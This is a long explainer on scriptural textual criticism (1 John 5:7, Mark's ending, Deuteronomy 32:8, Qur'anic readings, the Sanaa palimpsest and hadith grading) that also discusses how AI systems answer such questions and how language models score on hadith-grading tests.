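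Ten Greek manuscripts contain the words in some form, and about 500 do not. Elijah Hixson examined all ten for the blog Evangelical Textual Criticism (2020). The earliest to have the words dates from 1362–63, more than twelve centuries after the letter. It has Latin and Greek side by side, and its Greek lacks the word "the" before "Father", "Word" and "Holy Spirit". Greek normally uses "the" there, but Latin has no word for it, so the scribe probably translated from Latin. A Franciscan made the next, Codex Montfortianus, in about 1495–1521. He copied this part of the New Testament from a manuscript that still exists and does not have the words. Three more date from the 1570s or later, and their scribes seem to have taken the words from printed books.

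In the other five manuscripts, somebody later added the words in the margin. A priest in Munich signed and dated one of these notes in June 1785. Another is in a tenth-century manuscript in Oxford, but a catalogue printed in 1854 lists this manuscript as lacking the verse, so the note is probably later than the catalogue. An AI that reported "a tenth-century Greek manuscript contains the verse" would imply that the note is as old as the manuscript.

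The words have a much longer history in Latin. The earliest clear quotation is in a treatise from the 380s by Priscillian, a Spanish bishop, or one of his followers. Scribes probably copied the words into the text from an explanation of the Spirit, water and blood as symbols of the Trinity. Erasmus, the Dutch scholar who published the first printed Greek New Testament to go on sale, left them out in 1516 and 1519. Oseka (2013), in *Luther's Textual Study of the Greek New Testament*, reports that he did so partly because the words were missing from the ancient translations and from the writings of church fathers who quoted the passage word for word. After critics objected, Erasmus added the words to his third edition, in 1522, on the authority of Codex Montfortianus. Later printed editions kept them, and the King James translators followed those editions. Hixson rejects the popular story that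 Erasmus had promised to include the words if anyone could produce a Greek manuscript with them.

Some Protestants still defend the longer text, as *1 John 5:7–8* does in the Journal of Confessional Bibliology. Defenders point out that "there are three that bear record" occurs twice in it, so a scribe could have skipped from one to the other. They also cite Cyprian, a North African bishop who wrote in about 250 that scripture says of the Father, Son and Holy Spirit, "and these three are one". A skip is possible, but it would have had to affect every early Greek copy, and the Greek writers of the fourth century argued about the Trinity for decades without ever quoting the verse. Most scholars think Cyprian was interpreting the Spirit, water and blood as the Trinity.

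Many defenders also believe that God preserved the exact words of scripture in the text the church traditionally used. Manuscripts cannot refute that belief, but an AI should report it as a theological reason for accepting the disputed words. The doctrine of the Trinity does not depend on whether they are authentic. Hixson notes that Oneness Pentecostals, who reject the Trinity, quote the same words to support their own view.

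If someone asks whether 1 John 5:7 says that the Father, the Word and the Spirit are one, a good answer would be:

> It does in the King James Version. Most modern translations leave those words out, or put them in a footnote, because no known Greek manuscript from before the 1300s has them, except where someone added them later in the margin. They appear in Latin from the late fourth century. Nearly all textual scholars consider them an addition to the letter. Some Protestants defend them, partly because they believe God preserved the traditional text.

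A person who wants the King James wording for a choir programme needs only the quotation and the name of the translation.

### The ending of Mark

Mark 16:9–20, in which Jesus appears to the disciples after the resurrection, is also probably an addition, but the case is closer. Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus end Mark at verse 8, where the women flee from the empty tomb and tell nobody. Eusebius, a fourth-century bishop and historian, wrote that the accurate copies ended there. But almost all later Greek manuscripts have the twelve verses. Irenaeus, a bishop in Gaul, also quoted verse 19 as part of Mark in about 180, long before either codex existed.

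The style of Mark 16:9–20 suggests that the passage is not original. Verse 9 introduces Mary Magdalene as if for the first time, although Mark has just named her in verse 1. Some manuscripts have a different, shorter ending, and others have both. A scribe had good reason to extend a book that ended with frightened women, but little reason to remove a fuller ending. Most scholars therefore think that someone other than Mark wrote the verses, probably in the second century.

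An answer about either passage should say more than "it was added later." The verses in Mark are over a thousand years older than any Greek manuscript with the longer text of 1 John, and churches have read them as scripture since antiquity. The Catholic Church treats them as canonical regardless of who wrote them. A few churches in Appalachia handle poisonous snakes because of verse 18. Editors print the Mark passage in double brackets, and Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Changes to Expect with UBS6/NA29* (2025) reports that they now also print in double brackets all the other numbered verses that earlier editions had moved to the notes.

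### Israelites or heavenly beings in Deuteronomy

Most printed Hebrew Bibles follow the Masoretic Text, to which Jewish scholars called Masoretes added vowel signs and notes between about the seventh and tenth centuries. Editors can find evidence of much earlier wording in the Septuagint and the Dead Sea Scrolls. The Septuagint is the Greek translation that Jews began in the third century BC. The scrolls, found near Qumran from 1947 onwards, include Hebrew biblical manuscripts from before and around the time of Jesus.

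In the Masoretic Text of Deuteronomy 32:8, God divides the nations "according to the number of the sons of Israel". Nearly all Septuagint manuscripts have "angels of God". A Hebrew fragment from Qumran, 4QDeut^j, has "sons of God", a phrase the Hebrew Bible uses for heavenly beings. This suggests that the Greek wording, which had seemed to be a translator's liberty, was based on a Hebrew text like the fragment.

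Heiser (2001), in *Deuteronomy 32:8 and the Sons of God*, argues that "sons of God" is earlier than the Masoretic reading, "sons of Israel". More witnesses have "Israel", but they are later and depend on one another. He also argues that "sons of God" better explains the number in the verse. Genesis 10 lists seventy nations. On the Masoretic reading, they match the seventy members of Jacob's family who went to Egypt, but Heiser asks why God would fix the number of nations by a people that did not yet exist. In texts from Ugarit, an ancient city in Syria, the god El has seventy sons. If each nation had its own heavenly being, the next verse follows naturally, since it makes Israel the Lord's own share.

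One objection is that a scribe accidentally dropped some letters. The Hebrew for "Israel" ends in the letters that spell "El", or "God", so losing the first three letters would turn "sons of Israel" into "sons of El". Heiser replies that the fragment has the longer word *elohim*, which that accident would not produce. *The Sons of Israel or God?* (2023) raises the possibility that *elohim* was expanded from an earlier "El". A scribe who disliked the verse could then have changed "El" to "Israel" by adding three letters. But this possibility also weakens Heiser's reply, because a scribe could have expanded an accidental "El" too. At verse 43, however, the Greek and a Qumran manuscript again mention heavenly beings where the Masoretic Text does not, and a second accident of this kind is less likely than a deliberate change.

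Scholars do not always prefer the reading in the older witnesses. In Exodus 1:5, the Masoretic Text has seventy people in Jacob's family, while the Septuagint and Qumran manuscripts have seventy-five. Heiser prefers the Masoretic number. In Acts 7:14 Stephen, an early Christian, says seventy-five, which looks like a mistake to a reader whose Old Testament follows the Masoretic Text.

Tov (2023), in *Textual Criticism of the Torah*, cautions that such preferences rest on subjective reasoning and that some chapters may have circulated in more than one form from early on. Tov adds that all Jews today use the Masoretic Text of the Torah. "Sons of Israel" is therefore the right answer for someone preparing a synagogue reading, while "probably 'sons of God'" is the better answer for someone who asks what the poem originally said. Whether "sons of God" implies polytheism is a separate question.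 According to the Biblical Archaeology Society, the scholar Ronald Hendel thinks scribes removed the phrase because it sounded polytheistic. Heiser accepts the same reading but denies that it makes Israelite religion polytheistic.

### One consonantal text and several recitations

The usual printed Qur'an is not a critical edition. Sinai (2020) explains in *Beyond the Cairo Edition* that most modern printings descend from one published in Cairo in 1924, whose makers relied on medieval scholarship about spelling and recitation instead of comparing old manuscripts. People have also always learned the Qur'an by ear.

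The Qur'an's written basis is the *rasm*, or consonantal skeleton. *The Corpus of Qur'anic Readings (qirāʾāt)* (Shah 2020) gives the traditional account, in which a committee prepared the *rasm* for the caliph Uthman (d. 656). Reciters supply the vowels and the missing dots, and they do not all supply the same ones.

In the early tenth century Ibn Mujahid, a scholar in Baghdad, wrote a book that set out seven readings. Each is named after an earlier master. Three of the masters came from Kufa, and the others came from Medina, Mecca, Basra and Damascus. They had wide followings, and their readings fitted Uthman's skeleton. The authorities in Baghdad supported such limits. They made Ibn Shanabudh recant for reciting wordings outside the skeleton, and they made Ibn Miqsam recant for holding that any grammatical reading of it was acceptable, even if no teacher had handed it down. Later scholars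 accepted three more readings. Each of the ten has two main transmitters, which makes twenty versions.

Most Muslims today know the Qur'an in the version of Hafs, who transmitted the reading of Asim of Kufa. The Cairo edition follows this version. In much of North and West Africa, people use the version of Warsh, who transmitted the reading of Nafi of Medina. In the opening chapter, God is called "Master" (*maalik*) of the Day of Judgment in Hafs and "King" (*malik*) in Warsh. According to Harvard Arts & Humanities Research Computing's *Encyclopedia of the Variant Readings of the Qurʾān*, Muslims recited and taught many versions until the twentieth century, when the Cairo edition and the first complete recording of the Qur'an eclipsed most of them.

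### Washing or wiping the feet

Qur'an 5:6 tells believers how to prepare for prayer. In the order of the Arabic, they are to wash their faces and their hands to the elbows, and wipe their heads and their feet to the ankles. "Your feet" is *arjulakum* in some readings and *arjulikum* in others. The vowel that differs shows the word's grammatical case. The *a* puts "feet" in the same case as "faces", the object of "wash", which suggests washing the feet. The *i* puts it in the same case as "heads", which follows "wipe", and suggests wiping them.

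QuranTalk Blog (2024), citing a handbook by Waleed al-Meneese, lists Nafi, Ibn Amir, al-Kisa'i, Ya'qub and Hafs as reading *arjulakum*. The others read *arjulikum*, including Shu'ba, the second transmitter of Asim's reading, so "Asim's reading" does not identify a single wording here. Hafs and Warsh both have *arjulakum*, but because they often differ elsewhere, a chatbot might wrongly present this verse as an example of a difference between them.

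Sunni Muslims wash their feet before prayer and Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia group, wipe them. Both groups usually recite the Hafs version, and therefore the same vowel. WikiShia's *Al-Wudu' Verse* says that even *arjulakum* can depend on "wipe", because Arabic grammar allows the word to take the case of a direct object there. Sunni scholars have explained *arjulikum* in several ways. *Qira'at*, a guide to the readings on a widely used Qur'an website, mentions the argument that the verb for wiping can also mean washing, and the view that the verse does prescribe wiping but Muhammad's own guidance firmly establishes washing.

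Most of this disappears in English. The translation that accompanies the guide, Mustafa Khattab's *The Clear Quran*, has "wipe your heads, and wash your feet". The Arabic does not repeat "wash" before "your feet". Khattab had to choose because English has no case ending that would leave the matter open, but a reader who sees only the translation cannot know that he chose.

An AI could answer: "Qur'an 5:6 says to wash the face and hands and wipe the head. The recognised recitations differ by one vowel in the word for 'your feet', and that vowel can indicate washing or wiping. Sunnis wash their feet and Twelver Shia wipe theirs, and each side has an explanation of both readings."

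### The erased Qur'an from Sanaa

A manuscript from Yemen dates from a time when the consonants themselves still varied. According to the University of Hamburg's *A Qur'an written over the Qur'an*, restoration work at the Great Mosque of Sanaa in 1972 uncovered some 40,000 fragments of old Qur'ans. Among them were leaves of a palimpsest, a manuscript whose owners erased the first text and wrote another over it. Both texts are from the Qur'an, and the erased one is the only known physical example of a version whose consonantal skeleton differs from the standard one. The parchment probably dates from the first half of the seventh century, though the manuscript expert François Déroche favours a date later in that century.

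The erased text differs from the standard text mostly in small ways. At 9:73 it has "the fire" instead of "hell", and at 2:88 it has "wrongdoing" instead of "unbelief". Some phrases are longer, shorter or in a different position. Verse 9:85 seems to be missing, perhaps because of a scribe's mistake. The chapters come in a different order, but the surviving verses within them follow the standard order.

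In 2010 Behnam Sadeghi, a historian of early Islam, studied four leaves and argued that the erased text derives from the standard one or from something close to it. The erased text's extra words usually echo phrases elsewhere in the Qur'an, so a scribe could have added them by habit. Some of the standard text's extra words have no such parallels, so a scribe more likely left them out of the erased text than added them to the standard one.

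Sinai tried the argument on more of the manuscript, where the erased text has extra words in about eighteen places and the standard text in about six. At 9:16 the standard text has "those of you who strive", and the erased text adds "on his path". Sinai could not settle whether a scribe added the phrase because other verses have it or dropped it because the very similar verse 3:142 does not.

Scholars also disagree about what the erased text contains. Asma Hilali's 2017 edition leaves gaps where Sadeghi and Mohsen Goudarzi had read words in 2012, although both editions relied on the same images. Sinai briefly checked ultraviolet photographs, which supported Sadeghi and Goudarzi's readings in three places. Hilali argued that the leaves never belonged to a complete Qur'an. Éléonore Cellard has since reconstructed how the leaves fitted together and concluded that they did belong to one.

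The erased text of this manuscript differs from today's Qur'an, though people who ask about the manuscript have often heard that it matches perfectly. Others have heard that it proves the Qur'an was corrupted, which goes well beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that the erased version is the older one. As Sinai points out, Muslim sources themselves report that different versions circulated in the decades after Muhammad's death, and the kinds of variants they describe match those in the palimpsest.

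### Muslim doctrine and the historians' account

In mainstream Muslim belief the recognised readings are all part of the revelation. On this view Muhammad taught both *arjulakum* and *arjulikum*, and asking which is the original is a mistake. Qatar's religious affairs ministry, in a statement reported by the Gulf Times in January 2026, called the readings "authentically transmitted methods of pronouncing the words" and said they came from the Prophet through sound chains of transmission. Believers also cite a hadith in which Muhammad approves two men's different recitations of the same chapter and says that the Qur'an came down in seven *ahruf*, or modes. Muslim scholars disagree about what the modes were, but they generally distinguish them from Ibn Mujahid's seven readings.

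Historians confirm some of the traditional account. Sinai thinks it is reasonable to hold that the plausible dates for the Qur'an have narrowed to the seventh century, and that the standard consonantal skeleton must have become dominant early. In 2019 the linguist Marijn van Putten showed that early manuscripts share the same arbitrary spellings, which is strong evidence that they descend from a single written copy.

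The two accounts differ mainly over where individual readings came from. Many historians think that some arose when reciters interpreted the same bare letters differently. The "great sin" and "much sin" of 2:219 are a plausible example. But reciters agree about most of the words that the bare letters leave ambiguous, and they could hardly have done so unless the text had been continuously taught aloud. Early manuscripts can't be used to settle the question at 5:6, because they have no vowel signs.

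As with the Zohar, an answer can give both accounts if it labels each. It can accurately say that in mainstream Muslim doctrine both readings come from Muhammad, and that historians can trace them to reciters of the eighth century but cannot establish what Muhammad recited. An AI should not say that historians have proved or disproved the doctrine.

### Translations and verse numbers

Two accurate translations of the same words can seem to contradict each other. Exodus 20:13 is "Thou shalt not kill" in the King James Version and "You shall not murder" in the New International Version, because the Hebrew verb is narrower than "kill" and somewhat wider than "murder". English words whose meanings have changed also mislead readers. In the King James Version of 2 Thessalonians 2:7, "he who now letteth" means "he who now holds back", almost the opposite of the modern sense of "let".

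Translators also add words. Qur'an 4:34 tells husbands what to do about wives whose disobedience they fear, and most translators render the verb for the last step as "beat" or "strike". Abdullah Yusuf Ali's translation has "beat them (lightly)", but "lightly" has no counterpart in the Arabic. Laleh Bakhtiar's 2007 translation has "go away from them", a sense of the verb that few other translators accept here. An AI that quotes either version should name the translator and say that the wording is disputed.

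Even a correct reference can lead to the wrong verse:

| Passage | Where else it appears | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psalm 23, "The Lord is my shepherd" | Psalm 22 in the Septuagint and the Latin Vulgate | These join two earlier psalms into one. |
| Joel 2:28, "I will pour out my spirit" | Joel 3:1 in Hebrew Bibles | The chapter divisions differ. |
| Qur'an 5:6 | 5:7 in many Warsh editions | They follow the Medinan count, which divides the first verse of the chapter in two. |
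| *Bhagavad Gita*, chapter 13 | One number higher in some editions | They include an extra opening verse. |
| Acts 8:37 | Only in a footnote in many modern Bibles | Editors judge it a later addition, and the next verse keeps the number 38. |

A program that checks quotations against a single stored edition would wrongly report some of these as errors. A chatbot can make the same mistake when it tells a user that a verse "does not exist".

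### What an answer has to name

An answer that quotes scripture in translation should name the translation, and an abbreviation such as "(NIV)" is enough. It should also name the edition or recitation when another in common use would change the answer to the person's question.

The same passage can therefore need a label for one question and not for another. Every recognised reading of Qur'an 5:6 tells believers to wash their faces, so "yes" is enough for someone who asks whether it does. Someone who asks about feet needs to hear about the two readings. Mark reports the empty tomb with or without its last twelve verses, but whether Jesus appears to anyone after the resurrection depends on where the Gospel ends. "Jesus wept" is in every edition of John 11:35, so quoting it requires no note on the manuscripts.

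The user's words often show which text they have. A person who writes "Holy Ghost" and asks why 1 John 5:7 is shorter in a friend's Bible is almost certainly reading the King James Version or something close to it. The AI can begin from that text and explain the difference. If it cannot tell which edition a quotation comes from, it can quote the edition it has, name it, and say that the user's may differ.

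## How hadith are judged authentic

Readers can check the wording of a hadith in a printed collection, but its presence there proves only that the compiler recorded it. People usually want to know whether Muhammad said it. Muhammad died in 632, and the compiler al-Bukhari died in 870. In between, Muslims passed reports on by word of mouth and in notebooks, and some people invented them to win political or legal arguments or to encourage piety. Muslim critics developed a method for sorting these reports, and nearly every authenticity grade an AI can quote comes from it.

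### The five conditions for a sound hadith

Ibn al-Salah, who taught hadith in Damascus and died in 1245, wrote the textbook on which most later ones depend. His definition of a sound hadith (*sahih*) has five conditions:

1. The chain is continuous, so each narrator took the report directly from the one before.
2. Every narrator was upright, meaning a Muslim of good character whom people had no reason to think a liar.
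3. Every narrator was accurate, whether he relied on memory or on written notes.
4. The report is not anomalous, which means that it does not contradict what more reliable narrators passed on.
5. It has no hidden defect, a fault that appears only when a critic studies the report closely.

Critics checked the first condition using biographical dictionaries that list when narrators lived, where they travelled and who taught them. In many chains, a narrator reports "from" another man without specifying whether he heard him in person. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj accepted such a link if the two men lived at the same time and could have met, and the narrator did not habitually hide his sources. A stricter rule, usually credited to al-Bukhari, required evidence that they had met at least once, so two critics could agree on every biographical fact and still disagree about a chain.

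For the second and third conditions, critics gave each narrator a short verdict, such as "trustworthy", "truthful", "abandoned" or "liar". Al-Mizzi, a fourteenth-century Syrian scholar, gathered earlier critics' verdicts, which often conflict, in *Tahdhib al-Kamal*. Some verdicts cover only part of a narrator's life. Ibn Lahi'a, an Egyptian judge who died in 790, reportedly lost his books in a fire, and many critics trust only what certain students copied from him. Sunni critics don't assess the uprightness of the Companions, the Muslims who knew Muhammad personally, because Sunni doctrine holds that they were all upright.

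Critics judged the accuracy of a long-dead narrator by comparing his reports with those of others who had studied under the same teacher. If nine students agreed on the wording and the tenth often differed, critics concluded that the tenth had a poor memory or careless notes. Muslim describes this test in the introduction to his collection. The method is partly circular, since critics used reports to judge narrators and then used those judgments to assess the reports. But they usually judged a narrator on many reports, so any single report had little influence on the verdict.

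### Defects that only comparison reveals

Ibn al-Salah gives an example of a hidden defect. Ya'la ibn Ubayd reported from Sufyan al-Thawri, from Amr ibn Dinar, from the Companion Ibn Umar, that a buyer and a seller may each withdraw from a sale until they part. Every man in this chain was trustworthy, and each could have met the next. But Sufyan's other students named his source as Abdullah ibn Dinar, whom Ya'la had confused with Amr. Both men were reliable, so the wording remained sound. Nobody could have found the mistake by examining Ya'la's chain alone.

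Sometimes the comparison counts against the wording too. Hammam ibn Yahya reported from Ibn Jurayj, from al-Zuhri, from the Companion Anas ibn Malik, that Muhammad took off his ring before he entered the toilet. Abu Dawud, who compiled one of the six main Sunni collections, rejected this report and blamed Hammam for the mistake. He wrote that the report people knew from Ibn Jurayj had another narrator between Ibn Jurayj and al-Zuhri, and that it described Muhammad having a silver ring made and later throwing it away. Al-Tirmidhi, who compiled another of the six collections, accepted Hammam's report. An AI asked whether Hammam's report is authentic would have to say which of the two compilers it is following.

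### Good, weak and forged

A good hadith (*hasan*) falls slightly short of a sound one, usually because a narrator was honest but less precise. A weak hadith (*da'if*) fails one or more of the conditions, which makes the evidence for it inadequate but doesn't show that the report is false. Critics call a hadith forged (*mawdu'*) when they conclude that somebody made it up.

Critics also classify reports by the number of chains. A *mutawatir* report has so many narrators at every stage that they could not plausibly have agreed on a falsehood. All other reports are *ahad*. These are *mashhur* ("well known") if at least three people transmitted them at every stage, *aziz* ("rare") if the number falls to two at any stage, and *gharib* ("strange") if it falls to one. A report with one narrator at some stage can still be sound. The first hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, "Actions are judged by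 intentions", has only one accepted chain through its first four narrators: the caliph Umar, Alqama ibn Waqqas, Muhammad ibn Ibrahim and Yahya ibn Sa'id (died c. 760), who taught it to dozens of students.

According to *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which adapts the classical method to track claims in AI systems, one weak narrator limits the grade of a whole chain, but several independent chains can raise a report by one grade. Ibn al-Salah holds that further chains can make up for a narrator's poor memory, but not for a narrator whom critics suspected of lying or whose reports they abandoned.

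A second chain of narrators supports a report more when it is independent of the first. Critics didn't calculate this way, but suppose two honest narrators each have a one in five chance of garbling a report. If they learned it separately, the chance that both garbled it is one in twenty-five, and the chance that both garbled it in the same way is smaller still. If both learned it from the same forgetful man, the second chain adds almost nothing. A liar's chain may also add nothing, because he could have copied the words from someone else and invented new names for the chain. Critics often disagree about how weak a chain can be and still count as support, which explains many of the conflicting grades people find online.

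### "Seek knowledge, even in China"

The instruction to seek knowledge even unto China is among the most popular sayings credited to Muhammad, but none of the six main Sunni collections contains it. A longer version adds "for seeking knowledge is a duty for every Muslim". According to Utrecht Religie Forum's *Seeking Knowledge unto China* (2021), Chinese scholars and politicians often quote the saying to show a connection between China and the Islamic world.

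The best-known chain runs from Anas to Abu Atika to al-Hasan ibn Atiyya. A detailed comment on MuslimMatters (2007) says the words about China come only through these men, and calls the chain extremely weak. Abu Atika is the main problem. Al-Bukhari rejected his hadith, and al-Bazzar, who died in 905, wrote that nobody knew who he was or where he came from.

Another chain avoids Abu Atika. Al-Mawrid's *Seek Knowledge Even If You Have To Go To China* quotes it from a book by Ibn Abd al-Barr, an eleventh-century scholar from Muslim Spain. It runs from Anas through al-Zuhri and Sufyan ibn Uyayna, two of the most respected narrators, and later through Ya'qub ibn Ishaq al-Asqalani. Al-Dhahabi, a fourteenth-century critic, called al-Asqalani a liar. If al-Dhahabi was right, the famous names are no evidence for the report, because al-Asqalani could have attached them to any sentence.

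Islamic Portal's *Hadith* and Islamweb's *seek knowledge even if it was in china* quote several of the classical verdicts:

| Critic | Work | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Bazzar (d. 905) | *Musnad* | No basis, because Abu Atika is unknown |
| Ibn Hibban (d. 965) | *al-Majruhin*, on discredited narrators | False, with no basis |
| Al-Bayhaqi (d. 1066) | *Shu'ab al-Iman* | Well-known wording, weak chain |
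| Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201) | *al-Mawdu'at*, on forgeries | Forged |
| Al-Albani (d. 1999) | His series on weak and forged hadith | False |

Al-Bayhaqi's verdict is much milder than Ibn al-Jawzi's, and later critics complained that Ibn al-Jawzi often called reports forged when they were merely weak. According to a ruling on IslamQA, Ibn Abd al-Barr and some others were milder still and classed the saying as "good through other chains". That label came into use long after Ibn Abd al-Barr died in 1071, so it can't be his wording. The disagreement may come partly from the words about duty, which also circulate as a separate hadith with many more chains. Al-Mizzi thought those chains together might make that hadith good. His opinion doesn't apply to the words about China, which those chains lack.

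The comment on MuslimMatters adds that other passages in the Qur'an and hadith may support the saying's meaning. Such support may be a reason to like the saying, but it isn't evidence that Muhammad said it.

Mouhoub (2026), in *Islamic Large Language Models*, argues that a hadith's source and grade are part of the answer, because accurate wording without them can still mislead. A good answer about this saying would be:

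> Most Sunni critics do not consider the hadith "Seek knowledge, even as far as China" authentic. Its best-known chain depends on Abu Atika, whom al-Bazzar could not identify. Ibn Hibban called the saying false in *al-Majruhin*, and Ibn al-Jawzi listed it in his book of forgeries. Al-Bayhaqi said only that its chain was weak, and a few later scholars accepted it because it has more than one chain. All of them applied the Sunni rules for judging narrators and chains. "Seeking knowledge is a duty for every Muslim" is a separate hadith with better support.

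### Sunni and Twelver Shia standards

The saying about China also appears in *Misbah al-Shari'a*, a Shia work of disputed authorship, which credits it to Ali, Muhammad's son-in-law and the first Shia Imam. A verdict from al-Bayhaqi or Ibn al-Jawzi would not settle the saying's authenticity for a Twelver Shia reader, because Twelvers have their own hadith collections and critics.

The main Twelver collections are the Four Books of the tenth and eleventh centuries. Since the thirteenth century, most Twelver jurists have sorted reports into four grades. A report is sound if its chain reaches Muhammad or an Imam through narrators who were all upright Twelvers. It is reliable (*muwaththaq*) if the chain includes a trustworthy narrator from another group, and good if it includes a Twelver whom critics praised without clearly declaring him upright. Other reports are weak. By a count that later scholars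 often repeat, more than 9,000 of the roughly 16,000 reports in al-Kulayni's *al-Kafi*, the largest of the Four Books, are weak under this system. For most Twelver scholars, a report's inclusion in *al-Kafi* is therefore much weaker evidence of authenticity than inclusion in al-Bukhari's collection is for most Sunni scholars.

Some Twelvers objected to these grades. Early Twelver scholars had called a report sound when any good evidence supported it, such as its presence in several respected notebooks. The Akhbaris, a movement that became influential in the seventeenth century, argued that the compilers of the Four Books had seen those notebooks and that later jurists should not use a narrator's reputation to reject reports the compilers had chosen.

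Twelvers also judge the Companions individually. They generally distrust Abu Hurayra, the Companion with the most hadith in the Sunni collections, so a chain that a Sunni critic considers sound may be weak to a Twelver. Sometimes both communities accept a report but disagree about its meaning. Many scholars on both sides accept that Muhammad said, "Whoever has me as his master has Ali as his master." Twelvers take "master" to mean that Ali should lead the Muslims after Muhammad, while Sunnis usually take it to mean a friend or ally.

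According to Ahmad, most Islamic chatbots follow Sunni thought, though one called WisQu serves Shia users. A chatbot that calls a hadith "weak" without explanation is probably giving a Sunni grade, and a Shia user may not realise it.

### Al-Albani's new grades

Sunni grades can also change. In the twentieth century, Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani regraded thousands of hadith and divided four of the six main collections into separate volumes of acceptable and weak reports. Popular hadith websites often display his grades, so an AI that looks up a hadith may repeat a modern verdict as if all Muslims had always accepted it.

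Al-Albani also rejected a few reports in Muslim's collection, which most Sunni scholars treat as sound throughout. In one of them, Muhammad tells people to sacrifice only a mature animal, unless they can't find one. Al-Albani graded it weak because the narrator Abu al-Zubayr, who sometimes left out the person he had learned from, says only that the report is "from" the Companion Jabir. The Egyptian scholar Mahmud Sa'id Mamduh wrote a book accusing al-Albani of overstepping. Muslim's defenders argue that, as a ninth-century critic, he had access to Abu al-Zubayr's other reports and good reasons for trusting this one.

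Hasan al-Saqqaf, a Jordanian scholar, published lists of cases in which al-Albani had graded the same hadith or narrator differently in different books. Others objected that al-Albani had largely taught himself, without the usual years of study under recognised teachers. Some hadith specialists thought him too ready to grade a report as good because several weak chains supported it. His supporters reply that honest critics revise their views, and that in his long work on manuscripts in Damascus he found chains that many earlier scholars never saw.

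Scholars argued for centuries about whether later critics could issue new grades. Ibn al-Salah advised his contemporaries not to declare a hadith sound if no earlier authority had done so. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, disagreed and thought qualified scholars could make that judgment themselves. An AI can report a grade and who gave it without settling this dispute, as in "al-Albani graded it weak, though it is in Muslim's collection".

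### How historians date a hadith

Academic historians usually ask when a report first circulated and who spread it. In 1890 the Hungarian scholar Ignaz Goldziher argued that many hadith reflect political, legal and religious disputes from the two centuries after Muhammad, and are better evidence for those disputes than for Muhammad's life. In 1950 Joseph Schacht applied this view to Islamic law with two main arguments. He argued that if a jurist lost a dispute without citing a hadith that would have settled it in his favor, the hadith probably didn't exist yet. He also argued that chains tended to "grow backwards". An early book might attribute a ruling to an eighth-century jurist, while a later book gave the same ruling with a chain that reached Muhammad.

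Schacht also noticed that the chains of a report often meet in one person, whom he called the common link. G. H. A. Juynboll, a Dutch historian, developed this into a method for dating reports. For "Actions are judged by intentions", the common link is Yahya ibn Sa'id. Juynboll reasoned that if Muhammad's words had been widely known from the start, more than one line of transmission should survive from the 128 years before Yahya's death. He generally held the common link responsible for both the wording and the single line of names before him.

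Harald Motzki, a German historian, thought this went too far. A common link might simply be the first person to teach a report to large classes, and he would normally name only one source for it. Other lines could have died out. Motzki's method compares the wording of the reports as well as their chains:

1. Collect every surviving version of the report, with its chain.
2. Draw the chains as a tree and find the people in whom they meet.
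3. Compare the wordings, and see whether versions that share a narrator also share distinctive phrases.
4. If they do, and the versions still differ as independent retellings would, conclude that the shared narrator really passed the report on. Then reconstruct what he said.

If someone copied a text and invented a new chain for it, the copy's wording would probably resemble its source more closely than the chain's place in the tree suggests. Motzki applied the method to reports about the killing of Ibn Abi al-Huqayq, an opponent of Muhammad, and traced their shared core to around the year 700. That is earlier than Schacht's approach would usually allow, but about seventy years after Muhammad's death.

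Michael Cook, a historian at Princeton, raised a problem with any dating of hadith by their common links. Narrators sometimes had a motive to hide the colleague they had learned a report from and name that colleague's teacher instead. If several did so, the teacher would look like a common link even if he had never taught the report. Cook tested this method on prophecies he could date from the events they described, and it often gave the wrong date. Motzki's comparison of wordings guards against some of these errors, but only if omitting the colleague left traces in the text.

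Muslim scholars have answered the sceptics in detail. Muhammad Mustafa al-A'zami, an Indian scholar who studied at Cambridge, argued that people wrote hadith down much earlier than Schacht allowed. He added that narrators in distant cities gave closely matching reports, which they could hardly have arranged. He also rejected the argument from silence, because a jurist may not know every relevant hadith or may not write down every argument. His point about distant cities is strongest for reports with several early lines. It doesn't help much with the hadith on intentions, whose many lines all begin with Yahya.

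Jonathan Brown, an American historian and a Muslim, has argued that classical critics knew chains of transmission could be extended back to earlier figures. Their books on hidden defects contain many cases in which one narrator credits a saying to a Companion and another credits it to Muhammad, and the critics often chose the version that stopped at the Companion. Brown also objects to treating hadith as forged until proven authentic. That objection affects how much evidence a historian should demand, but there are still no other witnesses for the decades when a report has only one line of transmission.

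### "Graded sound" and "said by Muhammad"

Ibn al-Salah wrote that when critics call a hadith sound, they mean that it meets the conditions for soundness, and it need not be certain that Muhammad said it. When they call one unsound, they don't mean that it is necessarily a lie. He made an exception for most of the hadith in al-Bukhari and Muslim, which he thought certain because the Muslim community had accepted them. Al-Nawawi replied that most scholars considered even those only probable.

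"Muhammad said this" could be true of a hadith that every critic graded weak, because a forgetful narrator may remember correctly. "Historians trace this to about 760" doesn't mean that someone invented it in 760. An AI could answer a question about the hadith on intentions like this:

Al-Bukhari and Muslim both include the hadith "Actions are judged by intentions", and Sunni critics agree that it is sound. Historians can trace it with some confidence to Yahya ibn Sa'id, who died in about 760. He named three earlier narrators, ending with the caliph Umar. Historians have no separate line of transmission to check that part of the chain against, so they disagree about whether the hadith goes back to Muhammad.

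Someone who is choosing a hadith for a Friday sermon probably needs only the grade. A history student needs the rest.

### Tests of language models

When a user asks for a hadith's grade, a language model can repeat one that a critic recorded, or it can examine the chain of transmission and grade the hadith itself. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 give much more evidence about how well models repeat recorded grades than about how well they judge chains themselves.

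*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on about 1,000 questions about grading hadith. Each question gave a text without its chain of narrators and four choices, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 82.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 76.3% and GPT-5 with 76.1% among the models compared here. The much older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.5%. The ten models with the best overall scores all did worse on grading than on any other hadith task, although the paper calls sorting hadith into chapters the hardest task.

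Without the chain, a model can't check any of the narrators and can only recall a grade or guess from the wording. The "fabricated" items were also unusually easy, because the researchers took them from Arabic poems instead of from hadith that critics had exposed as forgeries. The correct answer for one of them, "Associate with the boor, and he will treat you roughly", was "not a hadith". If these items made up a quarter of the test, a model that recognised all of them and guessed at random among sound, good and weak for the others would score 50%. DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored lower, as did Fanar-Sadiq, an Arabic system that looks up Islamic sources, with 47.4%. By the same reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on the real hadith could have been as low as 77%.

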